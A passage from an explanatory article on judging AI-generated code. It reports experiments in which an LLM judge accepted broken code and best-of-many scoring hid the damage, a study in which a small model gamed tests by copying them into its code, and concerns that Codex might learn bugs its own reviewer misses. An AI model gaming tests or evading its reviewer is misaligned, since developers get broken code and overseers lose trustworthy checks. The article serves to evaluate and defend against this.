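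With the change, the share of problems for which the judge, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, accepted at least one of 32 answers fell only slightly, from 96.7% to 94.0%. It accepted 61% of the invalid answers, compared with 83% of the valid ones.

A fault in how the model files were saved or loaded could plausibly have caused the damage, though Fetanat couldn't determine the cause. The model trained on tests suffered nearly the same damage, at 63%, and both models had been fine in the first run, so this result doesn't show that the other model had learned to fool the judge. The judge is also an older open model, and a current one may be better at spotting stray brackets.

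The damage was harder to see when a problem counted as solved if the judge accepted any one of many attempts. With one attempt per problem, the judge scored the damaged model 16 percentage points below the original. With 128 attempts, the judge's gap was only 0.7 points, while tests still showed a gap of 16 points. A team tracking the judge's average verdict on single answers would have seen the drop.

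The judge's task was to assess whether code was correct, and none of the unparseable answers passed their tests, so approving any of them was an error. It would not always be an error about usefulness, since a developer can fix a stray bracket in seconds. But even if each repair is trivial, a tool whose answers need repair two thirds of the time is much less useful than one whose answers don't.

### Checks that don't depend on the judge

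The quickest countermeasure is to check that the code parses, which takes almost no time and doesn't require running it. Fetanat counted an answer as a success only if the judge accepted it and Python could parse it. At 128 attempts, this lowered the damaged model's score from 96.4% to 66.5%, while the original model's stayed at 97.2%. But parsing doesn't show whether the code works. With tests, the damaged model scored only 28.3%, although that figure is somewhat too low because many prompts didn't mention the function name that the tests expected.

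Models can also learn to game tests. *The Weakest Link* (2026) describes a small model that was rewarded for passing tests included in its prompts. It learned to copy the tests into its code and reached a pass rate of 92%, but scored only 1.8% on the paper's stricter measure. In one version of the training that also pushed the model to imitate a larger one, the result was a better model despite a lower pass rate of 50.4%, with a stricter score of 34%. Hiding some of the tests would have removed the easiest way to game them.

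OpenAI separates the checker that trains its coding model from the reviewer that developers use. False alarms are tolerable in training, so the training checker looks for as many mistakes as possible, and it can use information about the task that a reviewer wouldn't have. Trębacz and colleagues worry that with a single checker for both jobs, the coding model might learn habits that satisfy the checker but frustrate developers, such as writing overcautious code.

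The separation isn't complete, because the coder and the reviewer are the same underlying model. OpenAI therefore checks how often the reviewer's comments lead to changes. The rate is 46% on Codex's code and 53% on people's code, which OpenAI considers similar enough to suggest that oversight hasn't weakened. But if Codex learned to write bugs that the reviewer overlooks, the rate could stay the same, because those bugs would get no comments. A separate test also gives some reason for caution. On issues that people had already confirmed, the reviewer found a larger share in human-written code than in Codex's, and its performance on Codex's code dropped faster when it had less time to think.

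Bugs that surface after merging would be a better test, since they include those the reviewer missed. OpenAI reports fewer merged pull requests that later need a bug fix, but gives no figures. The equivalent test for usefulness is to have developers rate a fresh random sample of the code that selection or training produced, without seeing the judge's scores.
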